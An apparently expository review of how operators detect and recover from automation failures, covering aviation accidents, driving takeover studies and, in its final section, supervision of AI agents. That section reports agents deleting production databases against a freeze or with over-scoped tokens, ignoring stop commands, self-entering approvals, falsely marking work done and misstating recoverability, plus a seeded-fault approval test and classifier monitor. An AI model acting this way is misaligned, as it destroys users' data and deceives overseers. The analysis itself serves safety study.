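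The study also found no significant difference between captains and first officers, but this means little with so few pilots. If there had been six of each, and five captains but only one first officer had diagnosed a problem, the difference would still not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

The results also cannot show how often airline crews get into this kind of trouble, because the experimenters chose events likely to cause it. Using a confederate as co-pilot keeps the co-pilot's behaviour similar from flight to flight, but it may also have made diagnosis rarer, because a real colleague might have noticed the problem or offered another explanation.

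### What pilots can explain without time pressure

Mauro and colleagues' study helps to separate the effects of knowledge from those of time, because their pilots worked on paper. They gave each of 202 airline pilots short descriptions of three surprising events, from a set of five, and asked for as many explanations as possible. They analysed 178 of the questionnaires.

The pilots did best with an autopilot that flew through the localizer, the radio beam that lines an aircraft up with the runway, after a sharp turn towards it. A pilot flying by hand could overshoot in the same way. For this event, 83% gave only acceptable explanations. For the aircraft that would not level off, the figure was 49%. It fell to 21% for an aircraft that missed its altitude restrictions during a descent that the pilot had programmed properly, and 61% of pilots could not give a single acceptable explanation for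 that event. (The abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, but those numbers match the counts of pilots in the results rather than the percentages.)

The quality of the pilots' explanations was unrelated to their rank, flying hours or where they had learned about automation. Captains rated the flight management system as more understandable than first officers did, but explained the events no better. Very few pilots thought they knew only a little about automation.

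Some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft a pilot was flying at the time, so the figures could understate what pilots know about their own aircraft. The written descriptions also left out the displays, which might have offered clues. Still, many of these pilots could not explain the automation's behaviour even when they did not have to fly at the same time, so more time in the cockpit would not have been enough.

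### Lion Air Flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. It was one of the two accidents involving MCAS, the software that trimmed the nose down in response to a false angle-of-attack signal. The investigation also covered the previous flight, whose crew had the same problem and landed safely.

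Speed and altitude warning flags first appeared on the captain's display on 26 October. When they came back, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement's readings were off by 21 degrees, but the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, the captain's control column shook throughout to warn of a stall, messages showed that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down. The crew stopped the trimming by switching off the electric trim to the stabiliser, the horizontal tail surface that MCAS moved.

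They did this without any information about MCAS, which was in neither the flight manual nor the training. The generic action was enough to save that flight because they only had to recognise that the trim was moving when it should not, and the switches would have worked whatever the cause.

It helped the next crew less. After landing, the earlier pilots reported some of the malfunctions but not the shaking control column or that they had switched off the trim. The aircraft also had no working alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors, and the maintenance tasks for that disagreement could have fixed the problem. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the aircraft's earlier problems before Flight 610 took off.

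The flight recorders show fairly exactly what happened in the first minute. The times in the table are measured from when the captain's control column began to shake, just as the nose wheel left the runway. The table's inferences are ones the evidence could support, but the recorders do not show whether the pilots made them.

| Time | What the pilots could see or feel | What they could infer |
|---|---|---|
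| 19 seconds before | Airspeeds of 79 and 81 knots. The guidance on the captain's display pointed 1° down, and the first officer's pointed 13° up. | Very little unless they compared the two displays, since the speeds looked normal |
| 0 seconds | The captain's control column shook. | The aircraft was close to a stall, or the warning was false |
| 9 seconds | Airspeeds of 164 and 173 knots, which the first officer reported as disagreeing | At least one side had wrong data |
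| 37 seconds | Altitudes of 340 and 570 feet, which he also reported as disagreeing | One fault might lie behind both disagreements |
| Later, with the flaps retracted | The trim repeatedly moved the nose down. | Something was moving the stabiliser without a command from them, and switching off the trim might stop it |

The pilots could not have known that software they had never heard of was adjusting the trim because of a false angle-of-attack reading. The early symptoms pointed to a problem with the speed and altitude readings, and the crew began the matching checklist for disagreeing airspeeds. They did not identify the runaway stabiliser. It is hard to tell whether they had fixed on the airspeed problem or never had time to reconsider.

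The flight lasted about 11 minutes by the investigation's clock times, or about 13 according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from Australia's accident investigators. That is longer than the Hudson crew had, but the pilots had to diagnose the problem while flying the aircraft, dealing with several alerts and answering frequent radio calls. Within a minute of the first warning, a controller had told them to climb to 27,000 feet. The investigators concluded that the alerts, the repeated trimming and the radio traffic all contributed to the crew's difficulty in controlling the aircraft.

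A table also makes the answer look easier than it was. Woods and Sarter point out that reviewers who know how an accident ended can easily pick out the critical piece of information. At the time, it was one of several things competing for the pilots' attention, and nothing marked it as the most important.

### Whether better explanations would help

One response is to design automation that gives operators better explanations of its behaviour. Mauro and colleagues' results support this, since so many pilots could not explain ordinary autopilot behaviour. They argue that pilots should understand what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches that target or fails to. The pilots of both Lion Air flights did not even know that MCAS existed.

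Air France Flight 447 suggests a limit to this. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the probes that measured the Airbus A330's airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft went from cruising at 35,000 feet to hitting the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012), the report by the French investigation agency BEA, lists in its sequence of events control inputs that destabilised the flight path and the crew's failure to connect the loss of displayed airspeed with the appropriate procedure. *Flying* magazine quotes the investigators as describing "the total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

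To use that procedure, the crew had to recognise that their airspeed readings were no longer reliable, but they did not have to know that ice was the cause. An explanation of how ice blocks the probes would have been correct, but it would have given them more to take in while the aircraft was going out of control. A brief message identifying the unreliable function and the right procedure might have helped more, although the accident cannot prove this.

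Explanations therefore seem most useful before and after an emergency. Beforehand, operators can learn from them which symptoms occur together and how to respond. Afterwards, engineers can use them to find the cause, as they might have done with a full account of the Denpasar flight. During the emergency, an operator with only a few minutes mainly needs to know what to stop trusting and which action is safe. Earlier detection may help more than a fuller explanation, because it gives operators more time to use what they already know.

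After the Lion Air accident, Boeing updated its manuals and pilot training and changed the software. MCAS now activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can always override it with the control column. A crew with a failed sensor should therefore be able to keep control of the aircraft without working out why the trim moved.

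## Limiting the harm, taking over and returning to automation

Suppose a car's lane-keeping system starts to follow a line of old road paint instead of the edge of the lane, and the car heads for a barrier. Wiping mud off the camera might cure the fault, but the driver has more urgent things to do. In their usual order, the choices are:

- Stabilise. The driver brakes gently, so that the car takes longer to reach the barrier.
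- Override or disconnect. Turning the wheel against the system overrides it for a moment, and pressing its button switches it off.
- Take over by hand. The driver now steers and has to keep steering.
- Repair. The driver cleans the camera, or a mechanic recalibrates it.
- Confirm recovery. On a straight, empty road, the driver switches the system on and checks that it follows the right line.
- Check for side effects. The button may have switched off the cruise control too, in which case nothing has been keeping the car back from the one in front.
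- Hand control back. The driver lets the system steer again and watches it closely for a while.

Few events follow the whole list in order. The driver in this example needs to know as soon as the cruise control switches off, well before any repair.

Limiting harm usually comes before repairing the automation, because there is limited time to prevent harm and the repair can be done later. For air traffic control, Shorrock and Straeter also put limiting harm first and restoring the automated function second. They cite Brenlove's description of how controllers who lose radar switch to separation rules that work without it, and give little or no thought to the most direct route for each aircraft. Repair comes first only when it is the quickest way to limit the harm, for example when restarting a frozen display fixes it immediately.

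### A time budget

Suppose an error will do harm 40 seconds after it occurs. The operator takes 12 seconds to detect it, 15 to diagnose it and 8 to act, including the time the action needs to take effect. The figures are invented, but they show how much of the available time each stage uses.

| | Detection | Diagnosis | Action | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 12 s | 15 s | 8 s | 5 s |
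| Acting before diagnosis | 12 s | afterwards | 8 s | 20 s |
| Full sequence, detection takes twice as long | 24 s | 15 s | 8 s | 7 s too late |
| Acting before diagnosis, detection takes twice as long | 24 s | afterwards | 8 s | 8 s |

A five-second margin won't always be enough, because operators will sometimes take longer than the average of 12 seconds. If the time for each stage has a standard deviation of 30% of its average, and the stages vary independently, the full sequence will be too late about one time in five. If an operator who is slow at one stage tends to be slow at all of them, it will be too late almost one time in three. An operator who acts before diagnosis would hardly ever be too late under either assumption.

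Acting early helps only if the action is suitable. An operator who tries the wrong thing first has 20 seconds left but needs 23 to diagnose the problem and act again. The first action therefore needs to be safe under most of the likely explanations, as shutting down the reactor was. If it works, it often gives the operator more time. A driver who has slowed down will take longer to reach the barrier and can use the extra time to find out what is wrong.

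More automation may reduce the time operators have to respond while increasing the time they need. One aim of automating air traffic control is to let aircraft fly closer together, which leaves controllers less time to respond safely. Shorrock and Straeter describe a 1999 model by Christopher Wickens in which high automation also increases the time people need, because it makes them complacent, reduces their situation awareness and weakens their manual skills. The model was hypothetical, but experiments described later in this section test parts of it.

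Some failures leave operators hours to respond, which makes it easier to spend time on diagnosis. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014), ten Airbus A330 crews faced a fuel leak over the Atlantic in a simulator. One of the two computers that manage the fuel was out of service from the start. The other failed during the flight, which left the crews to manage the fuel themselves and helped to hide the leak. At 1.5 kilograms a second, the aircraft lost 900 kilograms of fuel during ten minutes of investigation, but the crews had enough to reach several airports. Acting hastily could also be worse than doing nothing, since moving fuel into a leaking tank loses more of it.

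Mohrmann and colleagues concluded that technical knowledge, an understanding of the diagnostic procedures and a suitable level of trust in the automation could improve performance considerably. They compared existing crews rather than training some and not others, so crews who knew the fuel system well may also have been better in other ways. The conclusion is still plausible for a slow leak. In the 40-second example, however, even an expert who halved the diagnosis time would gain less from that than from acting before diagnosing the error.

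### Stopping the automation

How much time an operator has to override automation depends on when the automation acts. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) uses a ten-level scale of decision automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves, so a wrong suggestion has no effect unless approved. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the person, who can only try to undo what it has done. With the figures above, a ten-second veto period would end two seconds before the operator detected the error.

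Operators also need to know whether their override has worked. The pilots at Nagoya could normally have disconnected the autopilot by pushing against it, but this time it stayed engaged and the aircraft became uncontrollable. Even a successful disconnection can jolt the aircraft, as it did on the Malaysia Airlines flight.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a driver to override automatic steering. In a simulator, 24 people repeatedly overtook slower traffic at a fixed 50 km/h, with no control over the pedals. In every automated trial, the automation failed to detect a motorcyclist and would have steered into them unless the driver intervened. With shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel throughout. With traded control, a light push on the wheel reduced the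 automation's force to zero, and the force gradually returned once the driver had stopped pushing for more than a second.

Drivers felt less that the car understood them the more their steering conflicted with the automation's. They commented that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance that matched their intentions improved it. George and colleagues regard these results as preliminary because the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university.

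In the traded version, a driver who swerved around the motorcyclist and then relaxed their grip would return control to a system that had still not detected the motorcyclist. A relaxed grip for one second is weak evidence that the danger is over, so a safer design might require the driver to switch the automated steering back on.

### What people were doing before the failure

In an experiment Endsley and Kiris published in 1995, people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. When the system failed, those who had worked with full automation were slower to decide for themselves than those who had worked with partial automation. Slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people with full automation had taken in information passively instead of using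 it to make decisions. A presentation hosted by NASA links this to the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they produced themselves better than what they only saw.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided the work more finely, into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation by giving each part to the person, the computer or both, and tested these levels with 30 people. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. University students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. There were too many to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. In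 two of their four ten-minute trials, control switched to manual three times, for a minute each time.

While everything worked, people gained most when the computer helped to carry out their choices, but the same help became a handicap when it failed. Kaber and Endsley report that people recovered more slowly, and dealt with fewer boxes by hand, after working at level 3, where they chose the boxes and queued them for the computer, or level 8, where the computer chose the boxes. Their explanation is that people who could plan ahead were thinking about future boxes and overlooked what was happening at the time, including the failure.

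Recovery therefore did not worsen with every increase in the level of automation, because level 3 left the whole strategy to the person. An operator can be working hard and making every decision, yet still be out of the loop about what is happening now. Shorrock and Straeter read the experiment as support for automation that implements the operator's decisions, but Endsley and Kaber found this best only under normal conditions.

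Better situation awareness also did not always go with better recovery. People understood the task better at the levels where they did not have to select the boxes, including level 8, where recovery was poor. Knowing which boxes matter most does not help much if the operator has not noticed that the computer has stopped eliminating them. However, Kaber and Endsley measured awareness in separate trials from the failures. They also had only 60 failure trials, about six at each of the ten levels, so the exact ranking of the levels is less reliable than the general finding about implementation.

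Studies of one-minute failures cannot show how people cope with longer ones. In Low and Donohoe's study, London controllers worked through emergency training exercises with medium to high traffic, and they became less sure where aircraft were as the failure continued. A controller may therefore take over well but gradually lose track of the aircraft, which is a good reason to reduce traffic early, while the controller still knows where they are.

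### The lumberjack dispute

Wickens called a general version of these findings the "lumberjack effect". The more work automation does, the worse people perform when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. Endsley has made a similar claim, which she calls the automation conundrum. According to *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), she argues that adding automation and making it more reliable both make operators less likely to notice critical information and less likely to be able to take over.

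The main statistical support for the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and others, which covered 18 experiments. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better in routine operation and their workload tended to fall, but they had lower situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from helping people interpret information to selecting actions. Because the meta-analysis summarised results by statistical significance, it is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it is.

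Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the effect in a realistic nuclear control room. Eight teams of three experienced operators each worked through four scenarios, with automation carrying out varying amounts of a checklist. In every scenario, a valve remained open. The teams did not perform significantly worse with more automation. Skraaning and Jamieson suggested that an effect found in simple laboratory tasks may not extend to experienced operators in a complex setting.

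Endsley had several objections to the study's method. It used only eight teams. The fault always involved a valve, so teams were unlikely to be surprised after the first scenario, and the published account did not report whether the order of the scenarios mattered. The study measured situation awareness by asking operators at the end how important various readings had been, by which time they could have worked out what was wrong. Endsley also argued that the effect should be weaker for people who only have a checklist to follow, and that good displays might have removed it.

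Her complaint about sample size is justified. With eight teams, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across teams. A smaller effect could still matter in a nuclear plant, and the study would probably miss it. Wickens and others had also pointed out that the operators rated the highly automated conditions significantly worse.

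However, Endsley is more lenient with evidence that supports her own view. She cites an experiment in which 20 air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but a difference at least that large would appear by chance about one time in seven. She also cites 26 aviation accidents and incidents, and finds that people were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness in more than half of them. Such records leave out the flights on which a crew with the same automation recovered without trouble, so they cannot show that more automation makes recovery less likely.

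Endsley replies that the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability, so a few studies that do not find it do not refute it. That is fair, but it also means that the name implies more than the evidence supports. The effect is well supported where automation selects and carries out actions while people are busy with something else. Griffiths and colleagues add to that evidence with their finding that participants resolved missed conflicts faster after working with a lower degree of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson have shown that the effect may be hard to find in an experienced team with clear displays and one task, but they have not shown that it is absent.

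### Drivers with seconds to act

Many driving experiments give the driver a takeover request, a warning to resume control. In a 2013 simulator study, Gold and colleagues issued the request either five or seven seconds before the car reached an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases. But those given five seconds braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots, while those given seven used part of the extra time to decide what to do. Takeover time is therefore an incomplete measure of safety, because a driver can take over quickly without checking the mirror and swerve into another car.

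A silent failure comes without a request to take over. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier experiments on such failures. Louw and colleagues found that drivers doing something else responded more slowly when lane-keeping failed silently, and left their lane more often. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers braked later after a silent failure than people driving by hand.

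Making drivers watch the road does not always prevent crashes when the automation fails. Victor and colleagues (2018) tested this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour. The car in front then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond to it. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object.

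Victor and colleagues attribute this to mismatched expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not understand in time that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. The car had driven well for half an hour, which gave them some reason to expect this.

Drivers could also see the obstacle without detecting the automation error, which was that the car did not brake. They could not detect this until the moment when the car would normally have started braking. Suppose an automated car usually begins to brake four seconds before it would reach an obstacle, and a driver needs three seconds to avoid one. A driver who waits to see what the car will do has one second to conclude that it is not going to brake. Someone driving by hand does not have to wait for the car to act, which may be why the manual drivers in Bianchi Piccinini's experiment braked sooner.

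A driver can avoid this trap by braking whenever there is doubt, but this leads to many unnecessary interventions. Otherwise, the driver needs to find out earlier that the car has not detected the obstacle. In a simulator study with 48 drivers, Wang and colleagues tested whether a display could help. Some drivers saw boxes around everything the car had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both and some saw neither. In a silent failure, the hazard had no box around it or the planned path ran straight through it.

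The boxes improved drivers' reported situation awareness most, and better awareness appeared to account for the displays' effect on takeovers. Showing the planned path did more for trust, but greater trust may not help when that path would hit a pedestrian. Only 12 drivers used each display. Each driver experienced six failures, which gave them more reason to be suspicious than someone whose car has worked well for a year.

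### A pilot alone at the controls

Airliners normally have a second pilot to share the work of recovery. Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about flying large airliners with only one pilot at the controls during the cruise, while the other rests. For EASA, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested this with crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. In one scenario, a passenger's illness gradually worsened. In the other, two faults led to the failure of two hydraulic systems. The researchers chose this failure because it gave the crew relatively many actions and messages to deal with.

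The pilot in command was always the one who rested, outside the simulator. The pilot flying could end the rest period at any time by pressing a call button, and the pilot in command returned after about two minutes. But the returning pilot could not touch anything or take part in decisions during a 15-minute recovery period, to allow for grogginess after sleep. Until it ended, the pilot flying had to manage alone and make any decision that could not wait.

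The second pilot cannot help with an error that does harm within seconds or even minutes. When trouble develops more slowly, it matters when the pilot flying calls for help. Calling at the first hydraulic fault would start the quarter of an hour sooner, before the second fault made matters worse, but it would also end a colleague's rest for what might turn out to be a minor problem. Rutten and colleagues set out to study the timing of this decision, among other things. They were also concerned that two pilots who have been apart cannot build up a shared understanding of the situation. The returning pilot needs a briefing, and only the pilot flying, who is already doing everything else, can give it.

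The trials were probably easier than real flights in some respects. The resting pilots waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar and did not sleep, and both pilots knew something would interrupt the rest. Rutten and colleagues intended the trials to identify possible hazards, and say they had too few participants to estimate how likely any hazard is.

### Losing manual skill

To take over from automation, an operator must be able to do the job by hand. Bainbridge expected this skill to decay, and a 1983 experiment by Shiff supports her. People who had been supervising the automation of a simulated industrial process were slower and less efficient at bringing it under control than people who had only operated it by hand, even though the supervisors had also received manual training. The supervisors may have lost some skill, or they may have known less about the state of the process when they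 took over. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

An operator who has lost track of the situation needs a better display or a minute to catch up, but neither will restore a lost manual skill. Practice might, although a few hours a year may not be enough for a skill that people once used every day.

Evidence of skill loss among working operators is weaker. Wiener and Curry reported in 1980 that flight crews were worried about losing proficiency, and by 1988 Wiener had found that pilots were routinely flying by hand to prevent it. This shows that pilots took the problem seriously, but it doesn't measure how much skill they had lost. In 2004, Shorrock and Straeter found little or no objective field evidence of skill loss among air traffic controllers. Their reasons were that controllers did not yet have much automation and that such effects are hard to demonstrate in safety-critical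 workplaces.

In some cases, operators never had sufficient skill. Shorrock and Straeter point out that if designers automated a task because people did it badly, it makes little sense to expect people to do it well when the automation fails. The workload may also have grown to match what the automation can handle. Suppose a controller can manage 15 aircraft with automation and nine without. If the automation fails when there are 15, practice at handling nine won't enable the controller to manage the other six, so someone has to divert traffic or stop more from arriving. Hopkin, a researcher on air traffic control, wrote in 1998 that controllers might for a time still be able to perform the tasks essential to safety without their current automation, though not efficiently.

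### Going back to automation

Before handing control back to the automation, someone has to decide whether the repair has worked, and a few successful operations are weak evidence. If a function was failing once in every 20 uses and the repair did nothing, there is still a 36% chance that the next 20 uses will all go well. That chance falls below 5% only after about 60 uses. Where waiting that long is impractical, engineers can recreate the conditions that caused the failure and see whether it returns. This gives much stronger evidence than ordinary use, but they can only do it if they know the cause.

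Repaired automation may also have outdated information, because controllers change routes and altitudes while they work by hand. Hopkin pointed out that a controller who is busy keeping aircraft apart may have no time to enter all these changes. He expected that a centre might have to stay in the less efficient manual mode after the repair until conditions allowed the return. Handing back control too early could create a new error, because the automation would be working correctly but with outdated traffic data.

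In Low and Donohoe's study, controllers briefly searched more when the secondary radar came back, but not when the radar returned after a total failure. They might have been checking the restored data or only finding aircraft they had lost track of, and eye movements cannot show which.

Operators' trust can also be slow to match the state of the equipment. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray reported experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Trust fell when a fault occurred and recovered only gradually. In Singh and colleagues' flight simulation, people monitored best when the automation's reliability kept changing. Shorrock and Straeter suggest that this group may have trusted the automation less and so watched it more carefully.

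Some loss of trust after an error is therefore useful, but how much is reasonable depends on the cause. Operators have good reason to remain wary if the fault disappeared without explanation, but less if engineers found a broken sensor and replaced it, because the error is then a poor guide to how the automation will behave. Sanchez's participants might not have made this distinction, since their opinion of an aid depended heavily on how recent its errors were. Operators could at least make it if they were told what failed and what engineers did about it.

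Lee and Moray later found that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than their own ability to do the task by hand. An operator who is out of practice may therefore expect to do worse by hand and return to automation that has just failed, even if their trust in it has not recovered.

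## Supervising AI agents that act between human checks

An AI agent takes several actions towards a user's goal before a person is involved again. For example, a coding agent told to fix a login bug might read the program, change several files, run tests and publish the new version, choosing each step based on the last. The user set the goal but may not know which steps to expect, so even a careful user can struggle to tell whether a particular step is an error.

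### What changes when the automation chooses its own steps

For decades, people have supervised machines with only occasional checks. But *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier research on such supervision dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions. Ordinary users now delegate open-ended tasks in everyday language.

Errors can carry forward from one step to the next. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. An agent that misreads a file early on may write code that fits the misreading and then tests that fit the code. The tests will pass, but they aren't an independent check because they are based on the same misreading.

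The user may also see only a summary written by the agent. *PARIS* (2026) describes a system of agents that carries out systematic literature reviews. In one case, its progress tracker listed the outline as approved while the outline file was still awaiting approval, because an agent had entered the approval itself as free text. In another, the coordinating agent marked an analysis as done although its output file did not exist. Someone who read only the tracker would have believed both entries. The proposed remedy is to block the next step until a person has written an approval file, in the first case, or the analysis file exists, in the second.

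A person supervising an AI agent may have no familiar way to take over manually. A pilot who distrusts the autopilot can fly by hand, but someone whose agent has written a program in a language they don't know cannot do the programming themselves. Even an expert must first read the agent's code before taking control, which takes time.

Finally, some actions cannot be undone. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted an entire section of a user's drive. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, while testing what it could do with a booking system, removed someone from a waiting list and could not restore their place. That person had no dealings with the agent or its user, so they had no chance to notice or stop the error.

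### What 695 incidents contain

Both of these cases come from the taxonomy that Wang and colleagues built from two public collections of reported incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They checked 950 candidates against the news reports behind them and kept 695, which they sorted into 12 failure modes and two levels of autonomy. At low autonomy, the user takes part in each contribution the system makes, as in a conversation with a chatbot. At high autonomy, the system makes and carries out decisions while the user delegates, approves or observes. About two-thirds of the incidents (453) were at low autonomy, so much of the collection concerns chatbots and voice assistants rather than agents working alone.

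| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People do not know they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Users cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
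| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop the action | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempted stop or handover does not restore human control | 25 | 17 |
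| No effective repair | People cannot undo the action or put the outcome right | 22 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour gradually departs from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users come to depend on the agent for support, judgement or skill | 49 | 5 |

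One incident can count under several modes, so the rows add up to 1,142.

When AI systems had little autonomy, the errors people missed were mostly in finished outputs that looked correct. Deloitte, for instance, gave an Australian government department a report that cost A$440,000 and contained invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after publication.

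An undetected error could spread much further when an agent has high autonomy. Lovable, a service that builds apps with an AI agent, produced a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing in the process of building and publishing the apps caught the error. More than 170 apps went out with it, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Trying to open a protected page without logging in should have revealed the error, without anyone having to read the code.

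Other errors continued after someone had noticed them and tried to intervene. A director of alignment at Meta saw an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her emails in bulk and understood the error, but the commands to stop that she repeatedly sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she got to her computer and shut down the process, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. An Australian telecommunications company had a similar problem with a program that kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it would not have recalled the technicians already on the road.

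Wang and colleagues note that users who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they used to direct the agent. The most literal example is a low-autonomy incident in which a German man's Alexa speaker played loud music at 2am while he was out. He could not stop it from his phone, so his neighbours called the police, who went in and unplugged it.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

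The table shows 54 cases of "no timely intervention" at high autonomy and six at low autonomy. Nobody recorded how many tasks people gave to each kind of system, so these counts don't show that the failure is nine times as likely at high autonomy. If there were a million low-autonomy tasks and 10,000 high-autonomy ones, the rates would be six per million at low autonomy and 5,400 per million at high autonomy. If the numbers of tasks were reversed, the rates would be 600 per million at low autonomy and 54 per million at high autonomy.

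The collection also leaves out nearly all errors that users caught and corrected in time, because these errors seldom reach the news and Wang and colleagues excluded cases without actual failure or harm. The incidents therefore cannot show how often people catch agents' errors, or whether any safeguard helps them do so.

The collected incidents are better evidence of what kinds of failure occur. To check what their search had missed, the researchers examined 280 of the records it had left out. They found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all, but all 23 fitted an existing failure mode. Two coders who independently classified 139 incidents also agreed well.

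The central finding, that all 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy, is somewhat weaker than it sounds because the researchers derived the modes from mostly low-autonomy incidents. They acknowledge that a different mix might have produced different categories. The high-autonomy incidents were also mostly recent, so some differences between the levels may reflect newer products or changes in what journalists report.

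### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit ran destructive commands that deleted a production database, which holds a service's live data. Jason Lemkin, a founder who was using the agent, had imposed a freeze on changes and repeatedly told it not to make any.

Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete. The agent reported in a message that it had deleted the database without permission during the freeze, but it did not explain why the freeze had failed. Wang and colleagues offer a general explanation. A prohibition typed into a prompt does not make the action impossible, because it arrives through the same channel as every other instruction and the agent weighs it against them.

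Lemkin wrote at the time that the agent had told him the deleted data could not be recovered with a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the database. In fact, the rollback worked. Because the agent had reported the deletion accurately, a user might have trusted its assessment of the damage too and given up on recoverable data. It is safer to check the state of the backups directly, or with the database provider, before accepting an agent's account of it.

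In 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database of the company PocketOS and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment, and it used an access token issued for managing internet domains that also allowed it to destroy production data. Hardly anyone could have read the command, understood it and stopped it so quickly.

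Afterwards, the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". An engineer would learn much more from the token's scope than from this apology, which reads like an explanation but doesn't identify anything to change. Removing the token's access to production data would prevent it from causing another deletion.

### Approving, interrupting and reviewing

Suppose an agent will make a wrong calculation at step 10 of 50 and delete the wrong folder at step 30. A user who approves every step can prevent the deletion, but only by recognising one bad request among 50. A user who watches and interrupts has to be looking just before step 30 and realise what the agent is about to do. A user who reviews the result is too late to prevent the deletion, but may be the most likely to notice the wrong calculation, because its effect is visible in the finished work.

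Most of the data on what users do comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an individual action. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were safe, so this rate does not prove that users are careless.

A seeded fault, an error deliberately placed in a test, gives better evidence. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes a description of Anthropic's test. An outside company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports that only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands near the start of a session but only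 5% after more than 50 requests.

The testers worked in isolated environments, where approving a destructive command would do them little harm. People protecting their own files might be more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% shows fatigue only if the tests were otherwise comparable, and testers who had faced more than 50 requests may have been doing different tasks or working faster. Still, the overall rate is so low that it would have to be several times higher under realistic conditions for step approval to be a dependable safeguard.

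Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026) illustrate the value of recovery with a calculation in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*. If a system fails at a task 5% of the time and recovery also fails 5% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.25%. But recovery depends on someone catching the error. If users catch 13.6% of errors, as in the test, the failure rate falls only to about 4.3%.

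Anthropic published the test when it made "auto mode" the default for many users. In this mode, a separate AI program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those it rates as dangerous. In the test, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Knowing the share of safe commands it blocked would make this figure more informative, because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%.

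*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* also reports that, among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious unintended harm was found in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This does not establish that auto mode was safer, because users chose their mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The systems may also have flagged different kinds of sessions in the two modes.

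### Whether more checkpoints catch more errors

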